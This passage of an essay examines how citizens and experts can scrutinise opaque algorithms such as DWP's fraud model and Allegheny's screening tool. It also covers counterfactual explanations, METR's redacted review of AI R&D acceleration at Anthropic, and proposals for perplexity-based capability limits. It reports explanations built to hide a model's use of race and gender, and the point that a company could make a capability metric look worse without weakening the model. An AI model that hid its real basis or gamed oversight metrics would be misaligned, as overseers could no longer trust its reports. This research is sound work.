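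Software can supply some of the missing skill. In *End-User Audits* (2022), Michelle Lam and colleagues built a tool for examining Perspective, a system that scores online comments for toxicity. A user rates a few comments, and the tool predicts how she would rate many others and shows her where Perspective's scores would probably differ from hers. Seventeen people without technical training used it. They reproduced problems that experts had already found and raised less familiar ones, such as Perspective flagging slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. This worked because anyone can submit comments to Perspective and see the scores. Claimants can't submit made-up requests to DWP's model, so a similar tool wouldn't help them unless the department provided access.

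### Which lay people get a hearing

These campaigns were less ordinary than the term "user-driven" suggests. Li and colleagues checked the profiles of the ten accounts that posted most in each case and the ten whose posts got the most likes and shares. They counted someone as an expert if the profile showed a background in research, science or technology.

| Case | Experts among the ten most active accounts | Accounts with over 1,000 followers among the ten most liked and shared | What happened |
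|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter previews | 7 | 8 | Twitter removed the algorithm |
| ImageNet Roulette, an art project exposing offensive labels in a set of training images | 6 | 9 | About 600,000 images were removed from the set |
| Apple Card | 4 | 10 | The regulator investigated and found no illegal discrimination |
| Portrait AI, an app that made people of colour look white | 1 | 7 | The developer added an apology to the app's description |

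The Portrait AI campaign, which had the fewest experts among its most active accounts and no celebrities, achieved the least, but four cases are too few to show that this was the reason. Portrait AI was also an amusement with a single developer, and many people who posted its pictures were not trying to investigate anything. Li and colleagues chose cases that had attracted attention, so their study leaves out complaints that nobody noticed. If those came mostly from people without connections, the real disparity is wider than it appears in the table.

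Epstein saw a similar divide develop among AIDS activists. Those who had learned the science grew apart from those who had not, until the movement had its own experts and lay people. The credibility that activists had won for patients belonged mainly to patients who could talk like researchers.

In *Defending Democracy*, Gagrčin and Moe (2024) argue that researchers should study these inequalities more and rethink tests of what each individual can recall. Some groups are better equipped than others to interpret their experience, put it into words and criticise what causes it. People also rely on others for much of what they know. A claimant whose sister is a journalist may score no higher on a test than her neighbour, but she is far more likely to get an answer from the ministry. A single parent with two jobs also has less spare time to run experiments on an algorithm. Organisers can counter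 some of this by choosing participants by lot, which reaches people who would never volunteer.

### Whether AI literacy teaching narrows the gap

Teaching people more about AI will narrow the gap only if it reaches those who know least and helps them more than it helps everyone else, and neither is guaranteed. In DSIT's survey, 37 percent of British adults had taught themselves new digital skills in the past year, while 4 percent had taken a free course outside work and 2 percent had paid for one. People need to be fairly capable already to teach themselves, and only 59 percent of disabled adults said they could complete most digital tasks without difficulty, compared with 82 percent of other adults.

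The evidence on what teaching achieves is thin. Zhang and colleagues compared 186 teachers who had some previous training in AI literacy with 102 who had none. A distinct group of 30 teachers who rated themselves low and scored low appeared only among the untrained, and a group of 75 who somewhat overestimated themselves appeared only among the trained. The paper's interpretation is inconsistent, since its results present overestimation as peculiar to the trained teachers but its discussion associates training with more balanced self-assessment. The comparison couldn't settle the question, because teachers who already liked AI may have been the ones who sought out training. A short course might raise confidence faster than knowledge, which would make public meetings worse.

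Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, criticize what the courses teach. They examine four frameworks, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission and OECD. All four concentrate on operating AI tools, checking what they produce and using them responsibly. Lund and Teel argue that this trains people to be careful consumers of AI when they should be learning to take part in governing it. Alongside the practical skills, they would teach people to question whose interests and assumptions a system reflects, and to understand how governments regulate AI and how the public can influence them.

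This would help a claimant more than lessons on writing prompts, since she needs to know where to complain and what she is entitled to ask. Lund and Teel do not show that it would reduce inequality, and they say researchers still have to assess how well their approach works. They also observe that educated people gain more from AI because they are better able to question it. Educated people could easily gain more from a demanding course on the politics of AI, too.

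Critics of literacy programmes sometimes object that the programmes make individuals responsible for protecting themselves from systems that institutions built. Lund and Teel instead fault the usual courses for leaving out power, and their own proposal would ask more of individuals, who would have to investigate training data, follow regulation and campaign for their interests. The objection has some force against both the usual courses and Lund and Teel's proposal. Even an excellent course would not make DWP disclose anything, and it would be perverse to let DWP answer a complaint by saying that the claimant should have taken the course.

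*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that AI literacy is not enough on its own and that the necessary abilities should be spread across society. People affected by a decision need ways to find out what is at stake, get reasons and get help. Caseworkers, lawyers, engineers and officials need enough independent judgement to avoid approving decisions without scrutiny, and communities need places to argue about standards.

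This suggests teaching different things to different people. A claimant mainly needs to know that a model may be involved and whom to ask about it. A welfare adviser could learn to recognise suspicious patterns and ask the ministry precise questions, and would use that training far more. If she handles 300 claims a year, she might notice that payments stall after people move house, whereas a claimant who took the same course would have only her own case to go on.

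## Getting information and explanations that can be used

A welfare adviser who notices that payments stall after people move house can ask the ministry whether its model treats a recent move as a sign of fraud. The ministry might refuse to answer, or send her a technical document she cannot follow. Its analysts might also investigate and find no clear answer. Social scientists describe a system as opaque when outsiders cannot see its workings or cannot understand them.

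### Three sources of opacity

The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine thinks* (2016), traces opacity to deliberate secrecy by companies or states, to a lack of technical training, and to the nature and scale of machine learning. The third can prevent even an expert with full access from understanding a system. Anyone can understand a written rule such as "check everyone who moved in the past 90 days". A machine-learning model might combine hundreds of facts about each claimant, so that a recent move raises one person's score and lowers another's. An analyst could print out every number in the model and still be unable to tell the adviser in a sentence how it treats moving. She could, however, change the moving date in thousands of old files and see how the scores change, which would at least reveal the average effect.

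No single remedy deals with all three sources. DataEthics quotes Burrell's conclusion that lawyers, social scientists, computer scientists and specialists in the relevant field should work together, and that members of the public can report the exclusion and discrimination they experience. The adviser already has such a report but doesn't have these specialists to work with.

### When experts see different evidence

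Secrecy also creates inequality among experts. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic gave METR internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

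There is a serious reason to redact instructions for faster AI research. They would help competitors, and people who think AI is already advancing too quickly have grounds to want them kept secret. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell which reason explains a particular cut. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on it.

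METR says that much of the evidence missing from its public report had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might therefore have read it differently, but they can't try if they see only the public version. In the commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI closely, had to infer that METR's full case was stronger than the one it could publish. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report. A machine-learning professor outside METR is in much the same position as the unemployed statistics professor who claims Universal Credit, because both have the expertise to judge evidence they aren't allowed to see.

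A public version can also leave a different impression from a private one without being false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. The public version put the speed-up in research at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

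### What European law requires

METR saw the data because Anthropic agreed to show it. European Union law gives people some rights to information whether or not a company agrees, but several of these rights don't apply yet.

The oldest of these rights is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. People can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision seriously affects them. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this right to a case in which a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of how the credit agency had used the data, and that a complicated formula would not be sufficient. It suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result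 might be enough. If the agency claimed that the information contained trade secrets, it would have to give the information to a court or regulator, which would decide how much the customer could see.

The right is weaker when an employee makes the final decision, as at DWP. The court has held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if its recipient relies on it heavily. But to use this ruling, a claimant would need to know how heavily staff rely on the score.

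The newer AI Act sets duties according to how risky a system is. Its high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring, education, credit, policing and public benefits. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the main duties for these systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards by then. The main duties to give people information now apply as follows.

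| Duty | Who gets the information | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that someone is dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot, unless this is obvious | The user | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it | Anyone with suitable software | Since 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Supply instructions and technical information about a high-risk system | The organisation that uses it | From 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above |
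| Disclose that a high-risk system helps make a decision | The person whom the decision concerns | From 2 December 2027 |
| Explain the system's role in a harmful decision and the main elements of that decision | The affected person, on request | Formally since 2 August 2026 |

The last duty comes from Article 86 of the Act. The amendments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, do not change it. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027. Someone who invokes it before then will probably not get an explanation. Benefit claimants may wait longer, because public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless they significantly change the design first. The right to an explanation also has exceptions, which could matter for fraud detection.

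The amendments weakened another duty that affects the quality of explanations. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it, but now they must take measures to support staff in learning about it, without guaranteeing any particular level of knowledge. An official who barely understands a system could therefore still be required to explain it clearly to a claimant.

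None of the AI Act binds DWP, because Britain has left the EU.

### Telling people what to change

The court's suggestion in the Austrian case, that people could learn how different data would have changed the result, closely resembles a proposal by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018), they recommend telling people about a small change that would have led to another decision. If $x$ is the data on a person whom a model $f$ has rejected, the task is to find the closest alternative $x'$ that the model would accept:

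$$\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') = \text{accept}$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between the real data and the alternative. Suppose an immigration office gives applicants for a residence permit one point for every £100 in the bank and three points for every month in their current job, and accepts anyone with at least 50 points. An applicant with £2,000 and six months in her job has 20 + 18 = 38 points. She would have succeeded with another £1,200 or another four months in the job.

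An explanation like this is short, and a lay person can understand it. The office can also give it without publishing the model, which protects trade secrets and makes cheating harder. Defenders add that it gives people control over their lives, because someone who knows how to reverse a refusal can make plans. In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk accepts that a correct counterfactual gives applicants more power to get what they want, but argues that it also gives the state more power over them.

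Somebody has to choose which counterfactual a permit applicant hears. Suppose she would have qualified with either £1,200 more in savings or four more months in her job. If applicants' savings typically differ by £3,000 and their time in a job by 24 months, then £1,200 is 0.4 of a typical difference and four months is only 0.17. By that measure, the closest alternative is to stay in the job for four more months. If her boss is harassing her, this is terrible advice, but the office's data contain nothing about her boss. She might have preferred to borrow the money, but she can't know that this option exists, or whether the person who chose the measure had her interests in mind. If she badly needs the permit, she has little choice but to obey.

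Pamuk gives a harsher example, in which a child-protection agency passes on an algorithm's advice that parents get mental health treatment or move house to keep their child. Social workers can make equally intrusive demands, but parents can argue with them. Pamuk also thinks that an algorithm's advice is less likely to make sense to the parents, and that people who follow it reinforce the patterns the algorithm relies on, which makes the system harder to reform. The last claim seems doubtful as a general rule. An applicant who borrows £1,200 from her brother for a week gets the points without becoming better off, and if enough people do this, bank balances will become a worse guide to who can support themselves.

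Pamuk also objects that counterfactuals make a refusal look like the applicant's own shortcoming, implying that she needs to change and leaving the 50-point rule unquestioned. Wachter and colleagues would dispute this, because they also want counterfactuals to help people contest decisions. If an office had to admit that an applicant would have succeeded had she been white, she would have strong grounds for a complaint. Benefit claimants who suspect a "moving penalty" would learn a lot if several of them were told that they would have been paid on time had they not moved.

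Counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed a decision, can expose a system's terms as well as enforce them, provided that people receive several and can compare them with other people's. An office that gives only one, and omits anything the applicant can't change, withholds the information that would reveal discrimination. Computer scientists usually recommend omitting traits such as race because applicants can't act on advice to change them.

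### Opening up the model

An alternative is to disclose as much as possible about how the model works. For a complicated model, this usually involves a second, simpler calculation that approximates the model. Two popular methods are LIME, which fits a simple model to cases similar to the one in question, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs. If the average request scores 2 percent for fraud risk and a claimant's scores 9 percent, SHAP might account for the seven-point difference by adding four points for her recent move, two for her new bank account and two for the time of day, and subtracting one for her age.

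She learns more from this than from a counterfactual, but she still can't tell whether moving house is good evidence of fraud. The model may have learned the connection from past cases in which staff were unreasonably suspicious of people who had moved. To find out, she would need someone to examine those cases.

Pamuk argues that transparency mostly empowers experts. Disclosures give lay people too much technical detail and too little help interpreting it, so someone has to select, simplify and translate the information. Officials often don't understand the systems they use either, and they hire outside specialists, sometimes from the company that built the tool. These specialists gain influence over the government and the public without being accountable to voters. They also have to decide what counts as bias, which isn't a purely technical question. Pamuk's example is a child-welfare tool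 in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose unusual openness led mainly to disagreement among academics.

The people who prepare an explanation can also use it to mislead. Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani showed this in *"How do I fool you?"* (2020) with a model for bail decisions that relied on race and gender. Their explanations closely matched the model's decisions but replaced race and gender with correlated inputs. Law students who saw these explanations were much more willing to trust the model.

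Pamuk accepts that transparency can expose errors and is better than total secrecy. Her worry about intermediaries is most persuasive when they work for the government or the developer. It applies less well to the Public Law Project, the charity that found DWP's machine-learning trial in the department's accounts. Claimants depended on the charity's lawyers to notice the trial, but that was better for them than not knowing about it.

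### Do explanations improve judgement?

Explanations could still be worth having if they helped people tell good outputs from bad ones. Researchers usually test this by giving people advice from a model, with or without an explanation, and recording when they follow it.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some participants could see how it calculated the price. Those who saw the two-fact calculation were better at predicting the model's estimates, so in one sense they understood it, but they were no better at deciding when to follow it. Participants who saw a calculation were also worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, such as its estimate for a one-bedroom apartment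 with three bathrooms, apparently because the extra numbers distracted them.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether reviews were positive and answer questions from a law school admission test. Advice from an AI improved people's results, but explaining the advice did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

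An explanation can improve people's decisions by making them trust an AI more, even if they get no better at judging its answers. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80 percent of the time, and people accept 70 percent of its answers and reverse the rest, without being able to tell which are right. They will be right 62 percent of the time. If an explanation persuades them to accept 80 percent, they will be right 68 percent of the time. On questions where the AI is right only 40 percent of the time, the same explanation would lower their score from 46 to 44 percent. A study that tests people only with an accurate model could easily mistake persuasion for understanding.

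*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments and found no significant sign that explanations helped people and AI do better together. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), 731 people solved mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations did reduce blind reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route easy to check. A benefit claimant could easily check a statement that her file lists two bank accounts, but not a list of 40 weighted inputs.

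People can also judge better if they have to think before they see an AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested ways of forcing people to think, such as making them decide first. These methods reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants liked the most effective versions least. The benefits also went mainly to people who enjoy demanding thought, so such methods could improve citizens' judgment on average while widening the gap between them.

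These experiments suggest that explanations of single outputs often change how much people trust a model but seldom help them judge it, unless the explanations include something people can check. The participants were using a model's advice, not contesting a decision or overseeing a ministry. Hardly any experiments have tested whether a public defence of a whole system would help citizens more.

### Making officials defend the whole system

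Pamuk proposes a system-level justification, which is a public defence of a system's aims, trade-offs and effects that covers the staff, data and decision rule as well as the model. Pamuk lists five aspects of a decision that somebody could justify. The right-hand column of the table applies them to DWP's advances model.

| Aspect to justify | For the advances model |
|---|---|
| 1. Why the decision was appropriate in an individual case | Why staff refused this claimant |
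| 2. Why the algorithm or decision rule is justified | Why a recent move, say, should raise her score |
| 3. Why the system optimises a particular metric | Why the model looks for requests like those staff refused in the past |
| 4. How developers trained the algorithm to do this, and how well it does it | How many frauds and how many honest people the model flags |
| 5. How the system affects relations between people and the distribution of benefits and burdens | Who waits, who loses money, and who gains from the savings |

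Counterfactuals and technical transparency deal with the first two. Pamuk wants officials to concentrate on the other three, where people made choices they can explain in ordinary language. For example, people may not be able to say why a particular pattern in the data predicts fraud, but they can explain why they decided to look for fraud in this way and accept a certain number of mistakes.

The officials who buy and use a system would have to give the justification publicly, in places such as parliamentary committees and open hearings, where people can question them and a poor answer can have consequences for them. The system's designers might also have to answer for some choices. Pamuk doesn't expect everyone to accept the officials' reasons. The justification gives citizens something to argue about, and its success depends on that argument.

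Under this proposal, DWP could justify much of its fraud detection system in public while keeping the model itself secret. Someone planning to cheat could exploit knowledge of which inputs raise the score, but would learn little from how many honest people the model flags or why DWP accepts that number.

The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr (2019) think that governments can already explain their algorithms well enough. In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, they argue that American administrative law asks officials for reasons but doesn't require an intuitive link between each input and the decision, so officials can comply by explaining what an algorithm is for and showing that it does this reliably. Pamuk agrees that this may satisfy existing law but considers it too little for democratic accountability. Their positions overlap, because a statement of purpose and evidence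 of performance would cover much of the third and fourth aspects. They disagree mainly over the fifth, and over whether officials must satisfy a judge or the public.

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that individuals need explanations to look after their own interests, by planning ahead and by challenging mistakes. Pamuk's proposal doesn't meet this need. DWP could give parliament a flawless defence of its aims and error rates, and a claimant whom staff refused because of a mistyped date would still not know about the date. Pamuk's objections to counterfactuals don't remove the claimant's need for an explanation of her own case. A ministry ought to provide both a public defence of the system and explanations of individual decisions, especially since many people would first discover from their own case that the system needs defending.

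### Cancelled visas

Pamuk applies her argument to "Catch and Revoke", a US policy that Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced in March 2025. The State Department uses an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for posts supporting Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, and cancels the visas of students whose posts match this description. Within about six weeks, news organizations had counted 1,400 cancelled visas. The government at first cited a 1952 immigration law and later only a criminal records check. It didn't show students the evidence against them or explain what part the tool had played.

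A counterfactual explanation might show a student that she would have kept her visa if she had not posted "from the river to the sea", a pro-Palestinian slogan. Other students could use this information, but only by censoring themselves. Technical transparency might produce a list of phrases that the tool weights heavily, perhaps including verses from the Quran. That would raise suspicions of bias, but experts would have to investigate whether the tool flags any mention of a verse or considers the context.

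For a system-level justification, officials would have to state how they defined support for terrorism, whose posts they used as examples, whether they looked for every kind of terrorism or only one, and how the policy affects students from different countries. They would also have to defend the trade-off between missing a real supporter and expelling an innocent student. Suppose a tool scans a million students' accounts, correctly flags 200 supporters of terrorism and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other students. It correctly classifies 99.9 percent of the innocent students, yet about 1,000 of the 1,200 people it flags are innocent.

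This case also exposes a danger in Pamuk's approach. She wants politics to settle the standards for judging a system, but foreign students can't vote. A government could openly defend a high error rate and gain public approval for it. The philosopher Seth Lazar instead asks whether those who use algorithmic power meet procedural requirements such as clear rules, non-discrimination and proper authorisation. Such requirements protect people whom the majority dislikes. Pamuk regards political accountability as a supplement to legal challenges over rights, and here the students would need the courts more than a public debate.

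### The A-level algorithm

Her other main example supports the case for politics. In 2020 the British government cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide many university places, because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to award grades instead. Teachers ranked their students in each subject, and the algorithm assigned grades down the ranking based on the school's past results, adjusted for the students' earlier exam results.

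Suppose one in 20 of a school's physics students usually gets an A. If this year's class has 20 students with similar earlier results, the algorithm gives one A, to the top-ranked student. The student ranked second gets a lower grade, even if she is better than anyone the school has taught for years. Very small classes had too few students for this method, so Ofqual relied on teachers' predictions, which were more generous. Small classes were more common in private schools.

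Almost 40 percent of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered the biggest reductions. A counterfactual explanation would have been almost insulting, since a student can't change her school's past results. According to Pamuk, the explanation that mattered was the government's account of its aims, which were to limit grade inflation and keep the distribution of grades close to that of previous years. People could then connect these aims to the students who had lost out and identify who was responsible. After protests, the government replaced the algorithm's grades with the teachers'. The head of Ofqual resigned, and the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education lost his job.

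Pamuk argues that the algorithm would have passed Lazar's tests. The education secretary had authorised it, it followed rules, and it didn't discriminate by age, race, sex or religion. People were angry that the system had once again favoured private schools, a political complaint that the law didn't recognise. No court confirmed this reading of the law, because the government gave way before a judge could rule on the challenges students were preparing.

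The case is weaker evidence for system-level justifications than Pamuk suggests. Ofqual also published a technical report of more than 300 pages on results day, and statisticians and journalists quickly explained the effect of small classes to the public. Technical transparency therefore worked through expert intermediaries. The algorithm was also, as Pamuk acknowledges, a fairly simple set of rules with no machine learning, so people could understand it once someone explained it.

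The students had another advantage that benefit claimants lack. They all received their grades on the same morning, many knew roughly what their teachers had predicted, and they could compare results with classmates. They would probably have protested even if the government had explained nothing, whereas claimants would learn about a pattern in the DWP's refusals mainly from figures the department chose to publish.

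## Relying on experts whose claims one cannot check

Published figures help a claimant only if she can tell whether to believe them. Suppose a statistician at DWP says the fraud model treats people who have just moved house fairly, and a statistician at a charity says it doesn't. Both have doctorates, and she can't follow either analysis. Hardwig described lay people's trust in experts as at least partly blind. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought lay people could sometimes do better than trust blindly, and listed five kinds of evidence that might help them choose between two experts who disagree.

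### Five clues for a novice

A novice can start with the experts' own arguments. Much of what the experts say will be "esoteric", Goldman's word for statements that only specialists can assess, but a novice can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other doesn't, and take this as a sign of who knows more. The sign is weak, since a well-coached speaker also sounds fluent, and with a secret algorithm it may favour the wrong expert. DWP's statistician can answer everything because he or she has seen the training data, which the charity's statistician hasn't, so the charity's statistician will run out of answers first even if she is right.

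The novice can also count how many other experts agree with each side. Goldman shows when this is worth doing. Let $H$ be the claim that the model is fair, and let $X_H$ and $Y_H$ mean that experts X and Y believe it. Once the novice knows what X believes, Y's agreement is further evidence only if

$$P(Y_H \mid X_H, H) > P(Y_H \mid X_H, \neg H)$$

In other words, Y must be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Suppose the claimant initially puts the chance that the model is fair at 50 percent. DWP's statistician would call it fair 90 percent of the time if it were, and 60 percent of the time if it weren't, so her saying so raises the claimant's estimate to 60 percent. A consultant who merely rereads DWP's figures would agree with her 80 percent of the time in either case, so his agreement leaves the estimate at 60 percent. A researcher with her own data might agree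 80 percent of the time if the model were fair but only 20 percent if it weren't, so her agreement would raise the estimate to 86 percent. The claimant therefore needs to know where each expert got the evidence, which for government algorithms often comes from the government.

The next clue is an expert's credentials, which Goldman treats as another kind of agreement, because a university that awards a degree confirms that the holder has mastered the methods it considers fundamental. Credentials are most useful where a profession has settled what those methods are. Doctors need a licence, but in most places anyone can call herself an algorithm auditor, and a doctorate in machine learning is little evidence that its holder understands welfare benefits.

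Lay people can often discover an expert's interests more easily than anything else about her. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. But the people who know an algorithm best usually work for its builder or need the builder's permission to study it. A claimant who dismissed every expert with an interest might be left with none who had seen the data.

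Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. In 2000 only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anybody there will be able to check. A novice who sees someone get such predictions right repeatedly has good reason to trust the next one. Fraud models rarely allow this kind of test. If staff refuse an honest claimant, no later event shows the public that she was honest. DWP also plans to retrain its model, and the old version's record would be only a rough guide to the new one.

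### Can lay people apply the tests?

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic than Goldman. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she offers criteria that she thinks anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can use. The first is expertise, which she ranks from lay people through scientists in other fields to leading researchers in the field itself. The second is honesty, which is in doubt if an expert has a conflict of interest or a history of misleading claims. The third is "epistemic responsibility". Responsible experts submit their work to peer review, respond to criticism, and don't keep repeating claims that others have refuted. A lay person should then check whether the trustworthy experts agree. Anderson applies the criteria to climate change and finds a clear answer.

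Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that these are the right criteria but denies that novices can use them to settle a real dispute. People who reject climate science also have fluent speakers, and they explain away the consensus as groupthink. To answer that charge, a novice would have to know how much climate scientists should rely on one another, which takes expertise because the right amount differs between fields. Levy concludes that people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. A claimant comparing DWP's statistician with the charity's will accept the opinion of whichever organisation they already trust.

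In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020), C. Thi Nguyen argues that outsiders have a simple test of expertise in some fields but not in others. They can't do an engineer's calculations, but they can see whether her bridges stay up. Nguyen calls a field with no such test a "cognitive island", and thinks morality and art may be examples. On a cognitive island, people can recognise good experts only by their own judgement of the subject. Those with poor judgement therefore choose poor experts, whose advice makes their judgement worse. They can do this conscientiously and never discover the mistake.

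Anderson's criteria work well for ruling out someone who has no training, takes money from an oil company and ignores her critics. They worked for climate change partly because thousands of researchers had argued about it in public for decades. But perhaps only a dozen people outside DWP have looked closely at its fraud model, and they have reached no consensus. Whether a model is fair is also partly a moral question, so it falls at least partly within what Nguyen calls a cognitive island, a domain where people need expertise to recognise experts.

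### Four verdicts on one algorithm

Experts still disagree about the child-welfare tool in Allegheny County that Pamuk cites, although the county has been far more open than DWP. When someone phones the county's hotline to report that a child may be neglected, a screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since 2016 the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given the screener a score from 1 to 20, which estimates the risk that the county will remove the child from home within two years. The tool calculates the score from county records about the people named in the report, such as earlier reports to the hotline, time in jail and use of public mental health services. The county investigates the highest-scoring reports by default, though a supervisor can override this.

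The economist Rhema Vaithianathan and the social work researcher Emily Putnam-Hornstein led the team that built the tool. They trained it to predict removals because nobody has a complete record of which children suffered neglect. One objection is that the tool therefore predicts the county's habits rather than danger to children. The designers answered this in *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (2020), using hospital records, which don't depend on the county's decisions. Children with high scores had gone to hospital with injuries about three times as often as children with low scores. This is decent evidence that the score reflects some real danger, although an injury may be nobody's fault, and injuries may be more common in poor housing.

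The county also commissioned an evaluation from Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University (2019). They compared decisions before and after the county adopted the tool. They found that the tool had modestly improved the identification of children who needed help and had narrowed the gap between the rates at which the county opened cases on Black and white children. It had not made screeners more consistent with one another.

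For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied four years of decisions and interviewed the screeners. They found that if the algorithm alone had decided whom to investigate, the rate for Black children would have been 20 percentage points higher than for white children. The screeners reduced the gap to 9 points, partly because they knew what the algorithm overlooked and adjusted for it. The county objected that it had never let the tool decide alone.

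The political scientist Virginia Eubanks had already condemned the tool in *Automating Inequality* (2018). Middle-class parents who pay for a therapist or a nanny don't appear in the county's data for doing so, while poor parents who turn to public services do. Eubanks argued that the tool therefore treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting. She also noted that people in the county reported Black and biracial families about three and a half times as often as white ones. A fair-minded screener can't undo that disparity, and a model trained on past reports may reinforce it.

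All four verdicts could be correct. Suppose the hotline receives reports about 1,000 Black children and 1,000 white children, and the tool gives high scores to 500 of the Black children and 300 of the white children. In both groups, the county later removes 40 percent of the children with high scores and 10 percent of the others from their homes. A designer can say that the tool is unbiased because a high score means the same chance of removal for either race. A critic can say that it gives high scores to 50 percent of the Black children but only 30 percent of the white children. If the gap between Black and white children in screeners' decisions was 12 percentage points before the tool and is 9 points now, an evaluator can say that the tool has reduced disparities. And if the county removes Black children more readily than white children in equal danger, Eubanks can say that the equal removal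 rates conceal the bias.

More statistics won't show which of these comparisons matters most, and no public body in Allegheny has the job of deciding. The researchers published in separate journals and books, and the county replied to critics in its own statements. Parents don't even learn their score. The county published so much that outsiders can at least see that the experts are answering different questions. Pamuk counts the experts' disagreement against transparency, but secrecy would have been worse. Goldman's clues would not have revealed that the questions differed, because they help a novice choose between experts, and here she should ask each expert what they compared instead of choosing.

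### When the experts build what they judge

Few people understand the most advanced AI models except those who build them, so disputes about how to limit such models involve experts with a great deal at stake. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI companies should compare their models by "perplexity", which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Under his proposal, companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor AI. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also called for limits on how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

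A language model reads text in "tokens", which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the $N$ tokens that actually came next the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, then

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

A lower figure means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what those capabilities will be.

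Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own curve, but listed three drawbacks. One is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same first-stage results but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. Another model, GPT-4.5, predicted text better than o3 but scored only 137, according to a Chinese news report on the reply, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026). A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the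 more capable o3.

Kaplan also objects that a company could make its figure look worse without weakening the model. He adds that a limit on the first stage would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make AI behave in ways nobody intended.

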